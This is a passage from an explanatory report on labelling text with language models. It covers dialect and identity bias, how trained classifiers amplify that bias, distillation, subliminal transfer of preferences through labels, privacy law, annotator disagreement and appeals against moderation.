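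*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a similar split in chat answers. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often when a user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. The difference nearly disappeared when the request was in African American English instead, but the answers became more negative. The study did not involve labelling, so it gives no error rates for labels, but it supports testing stated identity and dialect separately. Haq and Saldías also describe earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues that supports this, in which GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race but made negative judgements from dialect alone.

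### Whether a small human sample would reveal the bias

Törnberg argues that the usual check, comparing the model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal these effects. The study collected no human labels and so did not test this claim, but the sample-size formula allows a rough check of it.

The claim is clearly right about names, because a human-labelled sample of ordinary size is too small to detect a gap of one or two percentage points. It is probably right about toxicity too. If the false positive rate were 17% for posts in the dialect and 8% for other posts, the forum would need about 210 harmless posts from each group to detect the difference. That is nearly ten times as many dialect posts as a random sample of 250 would contain.

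Human labels for ten or twenty texts in each dialect would reveal a gap as large as 77 points, as long as the team calculated the results for each dialect separately and the annotators did not share the bias. A check against human labels is weak when it relies on one overall score from a random sample, and a team can correct that without giving up human labels.

### Labelling Bangla hate speech under different identities

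Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, changed the identity of the labeller instead of the text. They collected 5,000 social media comments in Bangla (Bengali) and had 17 models sort them into five kinds of hateful comment and "not hateful". The models, which are old by now, include GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt told the model that it was an annotator who had or did not have a particular identity, such as being female, Muslim or a journalist.

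GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels when the annotator went from "journalist" to "not journalist". Gemini 1.5 Pro changed 21% between "female" and "not female", but only 4% between "Muslim" and "not Muslim". Llama 3.3 70B changed less than 4% in every comparison except politicians, where it changed 9%.

Hasan and colleagues treat every changed label as bias, but some changes may be ordinary instability. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed between 11% and 14% of its labels whichever identity the prompt altered. Stable labels can also be poor. Llama 3.2 3B changed only 0.6% of its labels between "female" and "not female", yet its agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.04).

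The study is a good reason to test the effect of an identity before giving one to a labelling model. It does not show whether models label comments about women or Muslims differently from comments about other people. To test that, a team would have to change the group that the comment mentions.

### Party names

A party's name can change a label, much as a person's name can. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment in which ten people had labelled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Each statement appeared either without a party name or with one of four, as in "We Greens stand for" a certain policy. In the repeat, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the statements.

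Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party to a statement raised the models' probability of choosing "negative" by 17.2 percentage points, and adding the Greens' name raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 points. These two names also influenced human coders, but the models' labels changed with the names of the two centrist parties too, which had no clear effect on people. In a second set of 200 statements on less divisive subjects, party names had no systematic effect on the models. The bias therefore seems to arise mainly when a party is known for its position on the subject.

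The party's name can help a model interpret an ambiguous statement, such as a promise to "take care of the situation with the immigrants". But labels that rely on the name are unsuitable for comparing parties' positions, because they partly reflect what the model already associated with each party. If the Freedom Party softened its manifesto, a researcher using these labels could wrongly conclude that its position had not changed.

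More recent studies also found that naming a source changes how models react to a text, though these studies didn't measure category labels. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models' ratings were very similar until the prompt named a source. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered all four models' ratings.

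Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, removed the names from 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They then had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play readers who supported or rejected each post. Attributing a post to the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, while attributing it to Santiago Abascal, of the radical-right Vox, lowered it by 0.19. Every post appeared under every name, so the difference cannot come from what the leaders wrote.

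### Human annotators are biased too

Replacing a biased model with human annotators may only replace one bias with another. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, cited by Gajewska and colleagues, more conservative annotators were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic but more likely to mark African American English as toxic. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. A team should therefore tell its annotators which dialect a text is in, and preferably include annotators who speak it.

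Human labels are also biased, but their bias isn't equivalent to a model's, because people's biases differ and some of them cancel out. In the Austrian experiment, the name of the centre-left Social Democrats led human coders to change neutral labels to positive and to negative about equally often. GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative.

Averaging removes only the part of the bias that differs between people. Suppose that 20 annotators each label an equal share of the forum's posts. On average, their false positive rate is 5 points higher for posts in the dialect than for other posts, and this gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across annotators. The gap in the combined labels will usually be between about 1 and 9 points. An annotator with a gap of 25 points would affect only a twentieth of the posts, but a model with that gap would affect all of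 them. The same bias would also be present in every other project that used the model, so later studies could confirm a false result.

A model is much easier to test than a group of annotators. A team can run thousands of matched pairs through it before labelling starts, which would be impractical with people.

### What reduces the bias

Masking names helps only if the rest of the text does not reveal the identities. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which examines how language models treat international conflicts, replaced the names of countries and of their leaders, capitals and well-known places. This lowered Claude's scores by 0.25 points for real pairs of countries but only 0.05 for fictional ones, so most of the change came from knowing which countries were involved. The experiment could not separate prejudice from useful knowledge. GLM-4.7 could still name both countries in about 10% of cases after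 this masking, compared with about 45% when the paper replaced only the countries' names.

Political texts are also hard to mask, because a post that defends the government's record obviously comes from the government. Using a simple keyword check, Yeste and colleagues found that 46% of their masked posts were implausible under at least one of the three leaders' names.

Masking does not address dialect. A team could first have a model rewrite the posts in standard English, but Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues in which models routinely distorted the sentiment of texts in African American English.

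Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party named in the statement, but the bias remained about as large. Changing the prompt helped somewhat with the abortion tweets. The best of four prompts, which had Mistral reason before answering, raised its estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 53.9%, still well below the human figure of 67.5%.

**Assigning a viewpoint.** Gajewska and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label hateful statements from the viewpoint of either a member of the group under discussion or an outsider. Gemini scored higher as an insider than as an outsider for all six groups, but it scored higher still with no assigned viewpoint. For statements about Black people, its macro-F1 was 0.795 without a viewpoint, 0.763 as a Black annotator and 0.755 as a White one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that matching the viewpoint to the group makes detection more accurate.

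Giving the model a more detailed character, with a biography based on Wikipedia articles, had mixed results. The insider version did better than the plain prompt for four groups but worse on statements about Muslims and Jewish people. With about 200 statements per group, chance could explain the smaller differences. The evidence is too weak to recommend assigning viewpoints as a general remedy.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* found that fine-tuning the language model often brought the exaggerated effect of sentiment in its labels closer to the effect in human labels. This is promising, but fine-tuning on biased human labels would teach the model their bias.

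Törnberg doubts that switching models reliably removes the bias, since the 19 models mostly leaned the same way. But the size of the gap varied widely, from 14.5 to 98.8 points on professional tone, so a matched-pair test can help a team choose a less biased model.

None of these studies measured how a majority vote affects the gap between groups, but the effect is easy to calculate for the forum. If three models each had false positive rates of 26% and 6% for the two groups, and made their mistakes independently, the majority vote would have rates of about 17% and 1%. Both groups would get fewer false positives, but the gap would narrow only from 20 points to 16. If the models all made the same mistakes, the vote would not change the rates.

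**Correcting each group's total.** A researcher who only wants to compare rates of abuse can leave the labels as they are and apply the correction for totals to each group separately, using a random sample from each that people have labelled. On average, this would bring the forum's rates of 31.4% and 13.4% back to 10%.

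## When training makes the bias larger

Correcting each group's total doesn't change the individual labels. A classifier trained on those labels can show a larger or smaller gap between groups in its decisions than the labels do. If the gap is about the same, the classifier has inherited the bias, and if it is larger, training has amplified the bias.

### Two gaps to compare

In a more extreme version of the forum's problem, the labelling model still wrongly flags 720 of the 9,000 harmless posts, but 600 of those are among the 1,000 harmless posts in one dialect. Its false positive rate is 60% for the dialect and 1.5% (120 of 8,000) for other posts, a gap of 58.5 percentage points. If the trained classifier then flags all the harmless posts in the dialect and no other harmless posts, its gap is 100 points, so training has added 41.5 points.

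The forum should calculate both gaps on the same human-labelled posts, none of them used in training. It should also compare recall between the groups. The equalized odds difference is the gap in recall or the gap in the false positive rate, whichever is larger. The demographic parity difference compares the share of posts flagged in each group. It needs no human labels, but it mixes errors with any real difference in how much abuse the groups post.

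Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the comparison of a model's bias with that of its training data in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied programs that describe photographs. The cook was a woman in 67% of the training photographs of cooking, but the trained program identified the cook as a woman 84% of the time. Across 212 activities, the imbalance between men and women grew by an average of 5 percentage points.

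Zhao and colleagues measure the change in a group's share of a category, which can mislead when one group is much smaller than the other. On the forum, suppose the dialect also has 100 abusive posts, 80 of them flagged. The dialect then makes up 45% of the flagged posts (680 of 1,520) but only 11% of all posts. If the classifier flags every post in the dialect and all the abuse elsewhere, its share of the flagged posts rises to 55%. With two groups, Zhao and colleagues treat a category as biased towards whichever group makes up more than half of it. The flags therefore start out biased towards the other posts, and the change counts as a reduction in bias. Comparing the groups' error rates avoids this problem.

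### How a 60% error rate becomes 100%

The classifier can reach a 100% false positive rate even when training works correctly. If it recognises the dialect but cannot predict which 600 harmless posts the labelling model flagged, it scores all 1,000 at 0.60 and flags them. This is also why it flagged every post quoting abuse in the earlier example. Had the labelling model flagged only 400, the classifier would score every post at 0.40 and flag none. The 26% false positive rate in the earlier dialect example would fall to zero for the same reason.

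Most classifiers can predict some of the labelling model's choices, and then the change is smaller. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for the case where the features of flagged and unflagged texts follow two bell curves of the same width. Let p be the share of texts flagged in the labels, and D the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The most accurate classifier then flags a share of

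1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 harmless posts in the dialect.

| Chance that a flagged post scores above an unflagged one | Classifier flags, if the labels flag 60% | Classifier flags, if the labels flag 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 62% | 38% |
| 76% | 68% | 32% |
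| 64% | 80% | 20% |
| 57% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |

The classifier overpredicts the majority label most when it is worst at predicting the labels. Leino and colleagues found roughly this pattern in four small real datasets. The classifier predicted the majority label 12 percentage points too often in the dataset where the two categories were hardest to separate, and only 2 points too often in one where this was much easier.

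A classifier that flags nothing in the dialect can also be unfair. If the classifier cannot recognise abuse in the dialect, it treats all 1,100 posts alike. With 400 false flags and 80 correct ones, the labels mark 44% of these posts as abusive, so the classifier flags none of them. The false positive rate falls to zero, but so does recall, and members who receive abuse in the dialect lose the protection that others have.

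### Soft labels and other cut-offs

If the forum raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the classifier would stop flagging the harmless posts that score 0.60. It would still flag the abusive posts it recognises, which score about 0.80. But if the forum lowered the cut-off to 0.2 to catch more abuse, the classifier could flag every harmless post in the dialect, even if the language model had labelled only 26% of them abusive. A team should therefore measure the gap again whenever it changes the cut-off.

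Soft labels help only if the labelling model is less sure of its false flags. Suppose it gives the 600 flagged posts a probability of 0.55 and the 400 unflagged ones 0.10. The average is 0.37, so a classifier trained on these soft labels flags none of the posts, whereas one trained on hard labels flags all of them. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.40, the average would be 0.73 and soft labels would not help.

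*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes another way to keep the proportions in the training data. Suppose two thirds of a set of photographs of women show nurses and the rest show doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses. A classifier that chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of "nurse", keeps the original proportion. On the forum this would hold the false positive rate at 60%, but identical posts could get different treatment, which would be hard for moderators to defend. A researcher who only needs a total can add up the probabilities instead.

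*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) found that bias amplification averaged 0.032 in a model's probabilities and 0.097 in its top predictions, so about two thirds of the latter appeared only when the probabilities were reduced to a single answer.

### Small classifiers, little data and short training

Some amplification comes from the classifier's own limits. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that it was relatively large in image classifiers with low capacity, which can learn only simple patterns. Amplification was lowest in models of intermediate capacity and higher in the largest ones.

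A classifier trained on too little data can also rely too much on weak clues. Leino and colleagues showed this in simulations where the two categories were equally common, so there was no majority for the classifier to exaggerate. When many weak clues pointed to one category, the classifier chose it too often, though the effect shrank as the training set grew. On the forum, the spellings and grammatical features of a dialect could act as weak clues. Each might appear in flagged posts only slightly more often than chance, but together they could outweigh the words that make a post abusive.

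In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why, when one group is much larger than another, training tends to produce a model that fits the larger group and neglects what is particular to the smaller one. They calculate a minimum amount of extra training needed to get past this stage. Their experiments used images and tables of data, not text. If the result also holds for text, stopping training early to avoid memorising wrong labels could leave a classifier worse at classifying text in a minority dialect.

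### Experiments with language models

There is little direct evidence about bias amplification in classifiers trained on a language model's labels. None of the experiments below measured the gap between groups both in a large language model's labels and in a small text classifier trained on them. The media-bias study by Horych and colleagues comes fairly close, since the predictions of its classifier trained on model-written labels changed more easily when one minority group replaced another. That result doesn't show whether training enlarged the effect.

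In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of real biographies and biographies it had written. They prompted it to write with several kinds of gender bias and varied the share of its own texts from 0 to 50%. They then tested how well it identified people's professions from 300 biographies per profession, half of them about women. Adding the model's own texts raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, for every kind of bias and every share they tested.

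A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini had a different result. Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased model-written ones, and the trained model then recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training in fairness may explain the change. A team therefore cannot assume that training will shift a bias in the expected direction.

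These experiments are only a rough guide to labelling, because the generated biographies could carry bias in their wording as well as in the stated profession. Li and colleagues also use the term "bias inheritance" to cover amplification. In one condition closer to labelling, the model wrote only the answers to existing survey questions, responding as a person from a particular culture might. The bias in this condition was not among the kinds the researchers found most harmful. But answering an opinion survey differs from applying a category scheme, and the trained model was a large language model rather than a small classifier.

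#### Repeated rounds of training

Bias may grow further if a model's outputs become training data for the next version. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 real biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it generated. The model generated these either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by following three real examples. In some runs, each round continued from the previous model, and in others, each round restarted from an earlier one. After each round, the model had to choose between two professions for real biographies.

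The table summarizes the differences in recall between men's and women's biographies across 28 professions. A higher figure means more inequality.

| | Real texts only | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing training, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| Continuing training, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Restarting, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
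| Restarting, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and argue that it comes before the general loss of ability known as model collapse. The first round supports this, since inequality rose in all four versions while scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. The later rounds are less consistent. In one version, inequality had returned almost to its starting level by round five, but the model had also become worse at the task overall. The paper's table has no error bars, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

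They also note that perplexity improved as inequality grew. This is weak evidence that the model was otherwise working well, because they measured perplexity on each round's training texts, and a model predicts its own writing more easily. As with Li and colleagues' biographies, the bias could pass through the generated text, so a forum can't use the figures to estimate how quickly bias would grow through labels.

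Taori and Hashimoto studied a loop that is closer to labelling, in which people supply the images and only some of the labels come from the model. Suppose each new batch has m human labels and k model labels, and training on any batch adds at most δ to the bias in it. Under their assumptions, the total increase never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 20 points when people supply a tenth of the new labels and 4 points when they supply half. The formula treats the human labels as the standard, so it doesn't limit any bias in those labels. In the paper's experiments, gender bias grew substantially when models labelled who was doing what in photographs, but bias stayed stable in a test where some image categories were more common than others. A forum that retrains its classifier on the classifier's own decisions should therefore keep adding new human labels.

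### Distillation with softened labels

Some training methods make the soft labels even softer. If a model gives category i a raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

With two categories, a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 becomes 0.73 at T = 3 and 0.58 at T = 9. The more probable category stays the same, but the classifier gets a less confident target.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, tested this on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. They trained BERT to separate toxic posts from normal ones, then trained the smaller DistilBERT on both BERT's soft labels and the human labels. The gaps below are equalized odds differences, in percentage points, between posts that mention gender or race and posts that do not. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

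| | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| DistilBERT, human labels only | 73.3% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| DistilBERT, T = 1 | 73.6% | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| DistilBERT, T = 5 | 74.1% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| DistilBERT, T = 9 | 73.7% | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Softer labels narrowed both gaps without lowering accuracy. At a temperature of 9, the gender gap was slightly smaller than BERT's, but the race gap was still nearly three times BERT's. On image datasets, the benefit disappeared at temperatures of 20 to 40 because the labels became almost uniform and carried little information.

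BERT was a favourable teacher because its gaps were much smaller than those of DistilBERT trained alone. If a labelling model had large gaps, a classifier that imitated it more closely might inherit more bias. DistilBERT was also trained partly on human labels, which many teams would not have for their whole training set.

Later work is less encouraging. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied image and sentence-pair models that rely on misleading shortcuts. They compared accuracy on ordinary examples with accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. Smaller models generally did worse than their teachers when the shortcut failed, and distillation improved little on training without a teacher. A larger teacher sometimes made matters worse. In one comparison using standard training, it increased the smallest model's drop in accuracy from 6.5 to 8.1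 points.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared groups within an ordinary test set, while Cheng and colleagues chose test examples that expose shortcuts. Treating a dialect as a sign of abuse is also a shortcut, so a forum should include in its test set both harmless posts in the dialect and abusive posts in standard English. Cheng and colleagues also found that distillation worked better between models of similar size, which is discouraging for anyone training BERT on labels from a model thousands of times larger.

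A method in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses one temperature for hateful examples and another for the rest. The temperature depends on the category, not on the group that a post concerns or comes from, so the method might help with rare categories but wouldn't directly address a gap between dialects.

### Preferences unrelated to the task

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on another model's outputs could also acquire that model's unrelated preferences, such as a favourite animal, even when the outputs did not mention them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that preferences can pass even through labels that only mark which of two answers is better, although the effect was uneven.

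This effect occurs mainly when both models start from the same base model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1, so it is less likely when the classifier comes from a different model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a shift in the labelling model's internal activity that leaves traces in its outputs. Training a copy on those outputs produces a similar shift. Another family represents concepts differently, so the same traces don't correspond to the same preference. Caution therefore matters most when a team fine-tunes the same open model that wrote its labels.

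However, using a different model family doesn't guarantee protection. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about particular people and places can pass between families through ordinary-looking text. That text carries much more information than a category label, and a classifier that can only answer "abusive" or "harmless" has few ways to express an unrelated preference. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues tested only simple traits. Bias against a dialect is a more immediate concern because it is in the labels themselves, so any classifier that recognises the dialect can learn it.

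### What reduces amplification, and at what cost

Adjusting a model's predictions can remove part of the amplification. Zhao and colleagues kept each activity's ratio of men to women in the predictions close to the ratio in the training data, which cut amplification by 40.5% in one task and 47.5% in another with almost no loss of performance. The correction in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* reduced amplification in the top predictions from 0.097 to 0.067, while accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. But both methods are designed to match the proportions in the training data, so on the forum even a perfect correction would only bring the dialect's false positive rate back to 60%.

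Leino and colleagues removed features that their classifiers had given too much weight. This eliminated 95% of the bias in one image classifier's predictions, and in some tests accuracy rose slightly. They also proved that some amplification can't be removed without losing accuracy, because the classifier is already making the best use of poor information. The forum's jump from 60% to 100% is an example of such amplification.

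However, "accuracy" in that proof means agreement with the labels, and the forum's labels are wrong. If the classifier stopped flagging the dialect's 1,000 harmless posts, its agreement with the labels on those posts would fall from 60% to 40%, but all 1,000 decisions would be right instead of wrong. A team should therefore use human reference labels to measure how any correction affects accuracy. Otherwise it may reject a change that makes the classifier both fairer and more accurate.

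Another option is to repair a finished classifier. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted small GPT-2 models using pairs of better and worse answers. Their measures of ethical judgement and truthfulness improved by 5% to 9% and 2% to 5% respectively, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%. They did not test for bias between groups, so the method may not help with dialect.

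The most direct remedy is to correct labels in the affected group before training. If reviewers corrected just over 100 of the 600 false flags, the harmless posts' scores would fall below 0.5 and the classifier would in principle flag none of them. Scores that close to the cut-off could easily rise above it in another training run, so it would be safer to correct 300, which would lower the scores to 0.30. To find 300 false flags, reviewers would have to read about 340 of the dialect's 680 flagged posts, which would cost about $64 at Pangakis and Wolken's rate for research assistants.

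That works well if the classifier can recognise abuse in the dialect. If it can't, it will also stop flagging the dialect's 100 abusive posts, and miss a tenth of all the abuse on the forum. The forum would also need to collect more human-labelled examples of abuse in the dialect, so that the classifier could learn to tell abuse from harmless posts.

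## Privacy, lost disagreement and disclosure

A forum that labels members' posts with a hosted language model sends those posts to an outside company, and collecting more human labels means showing them to annotators too. Someone who writes about being harassed may not expect either, and patients may not expect it of their doctors' notes. Sharing these texts can hurt people even if every label is correct and the team has all the rights it needs.

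### Sending texts to a provider

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any text about an identifiable person, including a public post. Removing usernames often doesn't make posts anonymous, because a search for a post's exact words may lead to its writer. The team needs a legal basis for using the texts, a contract that limits what the provider may do with them, and safeguards if the texts leave Europe. Stricter rules protect information about health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. Labels can be sensitive too, since a stance label attached to a username records that person's political opinion.

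American rules depend more on the sector. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a hospital generally has to sign a specific agreement with a provider before sending it identifiable notes. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic announced a healthcare version of Claude with "HIPAA-ready" infrastructure in January 2026, although the company's terms treated healthcare as a high-risk use requiring human oversight.

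Research ethics boards usually ask whether the people who wrote the texts consented to the research or could reasonably expect it, who will see the texts, and how long each party will keep them. A team therefore needs to know whether the model's provider trains on customers' inputs, how long it stores them and whether its staff can read them. The answers may differ between a free account and a paid one from the same company.

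### Labelling on the team's own computers

Running an open-weight model locally avoids sending the texts to a provider, and the labels can still be useful. The small Llama model that Shubeli and colleagues used fits on a single graphics card, but it made many mistakes with high confidence, so a team that handles medical notes should also test a larger local model.

A rented server is only a partial solution, because the hosting company still holds the texts. The GDPR also applies to local processing. If the team publishes the classifier, an outsider can sometimes work out whether a particular text was in its training data, which could reveal that someone was a patient at a certain clinic.

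Bias testing is another reason to work locally. Since the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has let developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. They must delete the data afterwards and must not let other parties receive or access it. Read literally, this rules out sending the data to a labelling provider. The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, so a team should start with matched pairs, which it can write without using anyone's personal information.

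### What a single label leaves out

People can disagree on questions such as offensiveness without anyone making a mistake. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities can shape what they consider offensive. Suppose 15% of the forum's members belong to a religious minority, and 80% of them find a joke about their religion abusive, but only 20% of other members do. Overall, 29% of members find it abusive, so a majority vote labels it harmless and the classifier never learns that most of the minority objected.

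Using a language model may make the loss of disagreement worse. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two models disagreed about the safety of 10–20% of chatbot answers. It cites earlier studies in which people disagreed more than models did on safety tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also concludes that language models' judgements show less disagreement than people's do.

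Some disagreement comes from vague instructions and isn't worth preserving. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying an underspecified category scheme increased agreement among people and between people and models. They also had 165 crowdworkers label the texts, and the crowdworkers agreed with the three researchers much less than the language models did. But all three researchers were doctoral students trained in political science, so a model that agrees with them may still misrepresent people with very different experiences.

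*AltRA-Test* (2026) used DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemma-3-12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed a test of whether they preserved the judgements that the annotators shared. When the researchers repeated the test within each group, only Gemma passed every time, and the other three all failed for Latinx annotators. Thirteen tests give a model more chances to fail than one does, and an unusual sample of Latinx annotators would have affected all three models. Still, the result shows that a model can score well overall and match one group poorly.

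A team can't easily look up whose views its model shares. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with groups defined by gender, age and region. It found mismatches across models and tasks, but on one dataset, different models were closest to different groups.

### Keeping the range of opinion

The simplest remedy is a soft label that records the share of people who chose each category, here 0.29 abusive and 0.71 harmless. A language model's probabilities are not a safe substitute, because they reflect its confidence in its own answer, which may have little to do with how many people would object. A team can compare the model's probabilities with the soft label by adding up the absolute differences, a measure called the Manhattan distance. If the model gives the joke a 0.05 probability of being abusive, the distance is |0.05 − 0.29| + |0.95 − 0.71| = 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking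 the model to reason for longer may not help, because according to *Beyond Consensus*, long reasoning mainly determines the final answer and does little to match the probabilities to people's answers.

A soft label also doesn't show who objected, so the 29% could be scattered across the forum or concentrated in the minority. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) instead estimates each group's average rating. In its data on offensiveness and politeness, the largest differences were between age groups.

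This approach requires annotators from every group. If five randomly chosen members labelled each post, 44% of the posts would have no annotator from the minority, so the forum would have to recruit minority annotators deliberately. Group averages also hide the fifth of the minority who didn't mind the joke. Keeping each annotator's label avoids that, but a published file that lists each person's age, gender and region could identify some of them.

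Having people correct the model's labels is a poor way to recover lost opinions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that annotators who see a model's suggestions are likely to adopt them, which reduces the variation in their labels.

A researcher can report the range of opinion on whether a joke is abusive, but a forum has to either remove the joke or leave it up. The forum could send a post to a moderator whenever most members of any group would find it abusive. That would take more of the moderators' time, and some members would think it too strict. The forum should state its choice openly in its category scheme, because otherwise the outcome will depend by default on how the labelling model was trained and prompted.

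### Paid annotators

Model-written labels are so cheap that they will probably replace much routine labelling work, though prices alone don't show how many annotators have lost income or moved to other tasks.

The remaining work may also be more unpleasant. About 25 of 250 random forum posts are abusive, compared with about 130 of 250 posts that the labelling model has flagged, so someone who checks only flagged posts reads about five times as much abuse. The forum should pay by the hour, limit the length of shifts and let people stop early without losing pay for the work they have done.

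#### Do crowdworkers use language models?

Labels collected from human annotators may come from a chatbot if the annotators ask one for the answers. The best recent evidence suggests that this is rare on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it had helped with only 1% of submissions. Just 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

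The true rate could be higher or lower. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, but the study didn't capture their use of other chatbots.

Language model use may be much more common on other platforms. In the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave the same short survey to about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group of using a language model for at least one written answer. The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the use from signs such as pasted text, but these limitations probably don't explain the whole gap.

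Copied answers matter most when they come from the labelling model, because the test then partly compares the model with itself. The forum's labels are 90.8% accurate. Measured accuracy would rise to 90.9% if 1% of the human reference labels were copied from the model, and to 98.2% if 80% were.

Catching individual workers who use language models is difficult. Over half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included multiple-choice or other fixed-format answers, but Prolific's AI detector covers only free text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed model-written responses, most often because of their style. Of those 44, 39% had rejected submissions and 39% had blocked workers. Style is weak evidence, so some of these workers may have lost pay unfairly. A team should get its reference labels from annotators it knows, or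 check each worker's record over several batches before rejecting submissions or blocking anyone.

### Challenging a wrong flag

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a forum to tell members why it removed a post and whether it used automation. All but small platforms must also handle complaints and cannot rely on automation alone to decide them. Under the GDPR, people can usually ask for human review if a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan.

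Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. Whoever used the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, but they delayed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the article will probably have little effect before December 2027.

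A classifier's score is a poor explanation because it shows only that a text resembles others that a language model put in the same category. A person should therefore reread the text and give a reason based on the written category scheme. Davidson and colleagues found that four of the five providers they studied, all except DeepSeek, had special requirements for high-stakes uses, and that Anthropic and OpenAI required human involvement. It is unclear whether these terms apply to a classifier that was only trained on labels from a provider's model, but human review is sensible either way.

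Appeals cannot replace testing, because most people don't appeal. If the classifier wrongly flagged 600 posts that quote abuse and one writer in ten appealed, 540 mistakes would go unreported. Successful appeals can reveal a systematic error, but they don't give an error rate, since the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

### The AI Act's rules on training data

The forum's moderation classifier is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists areas where AI systems can be high-risk, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, so a classifier that sorts job applications could qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples.

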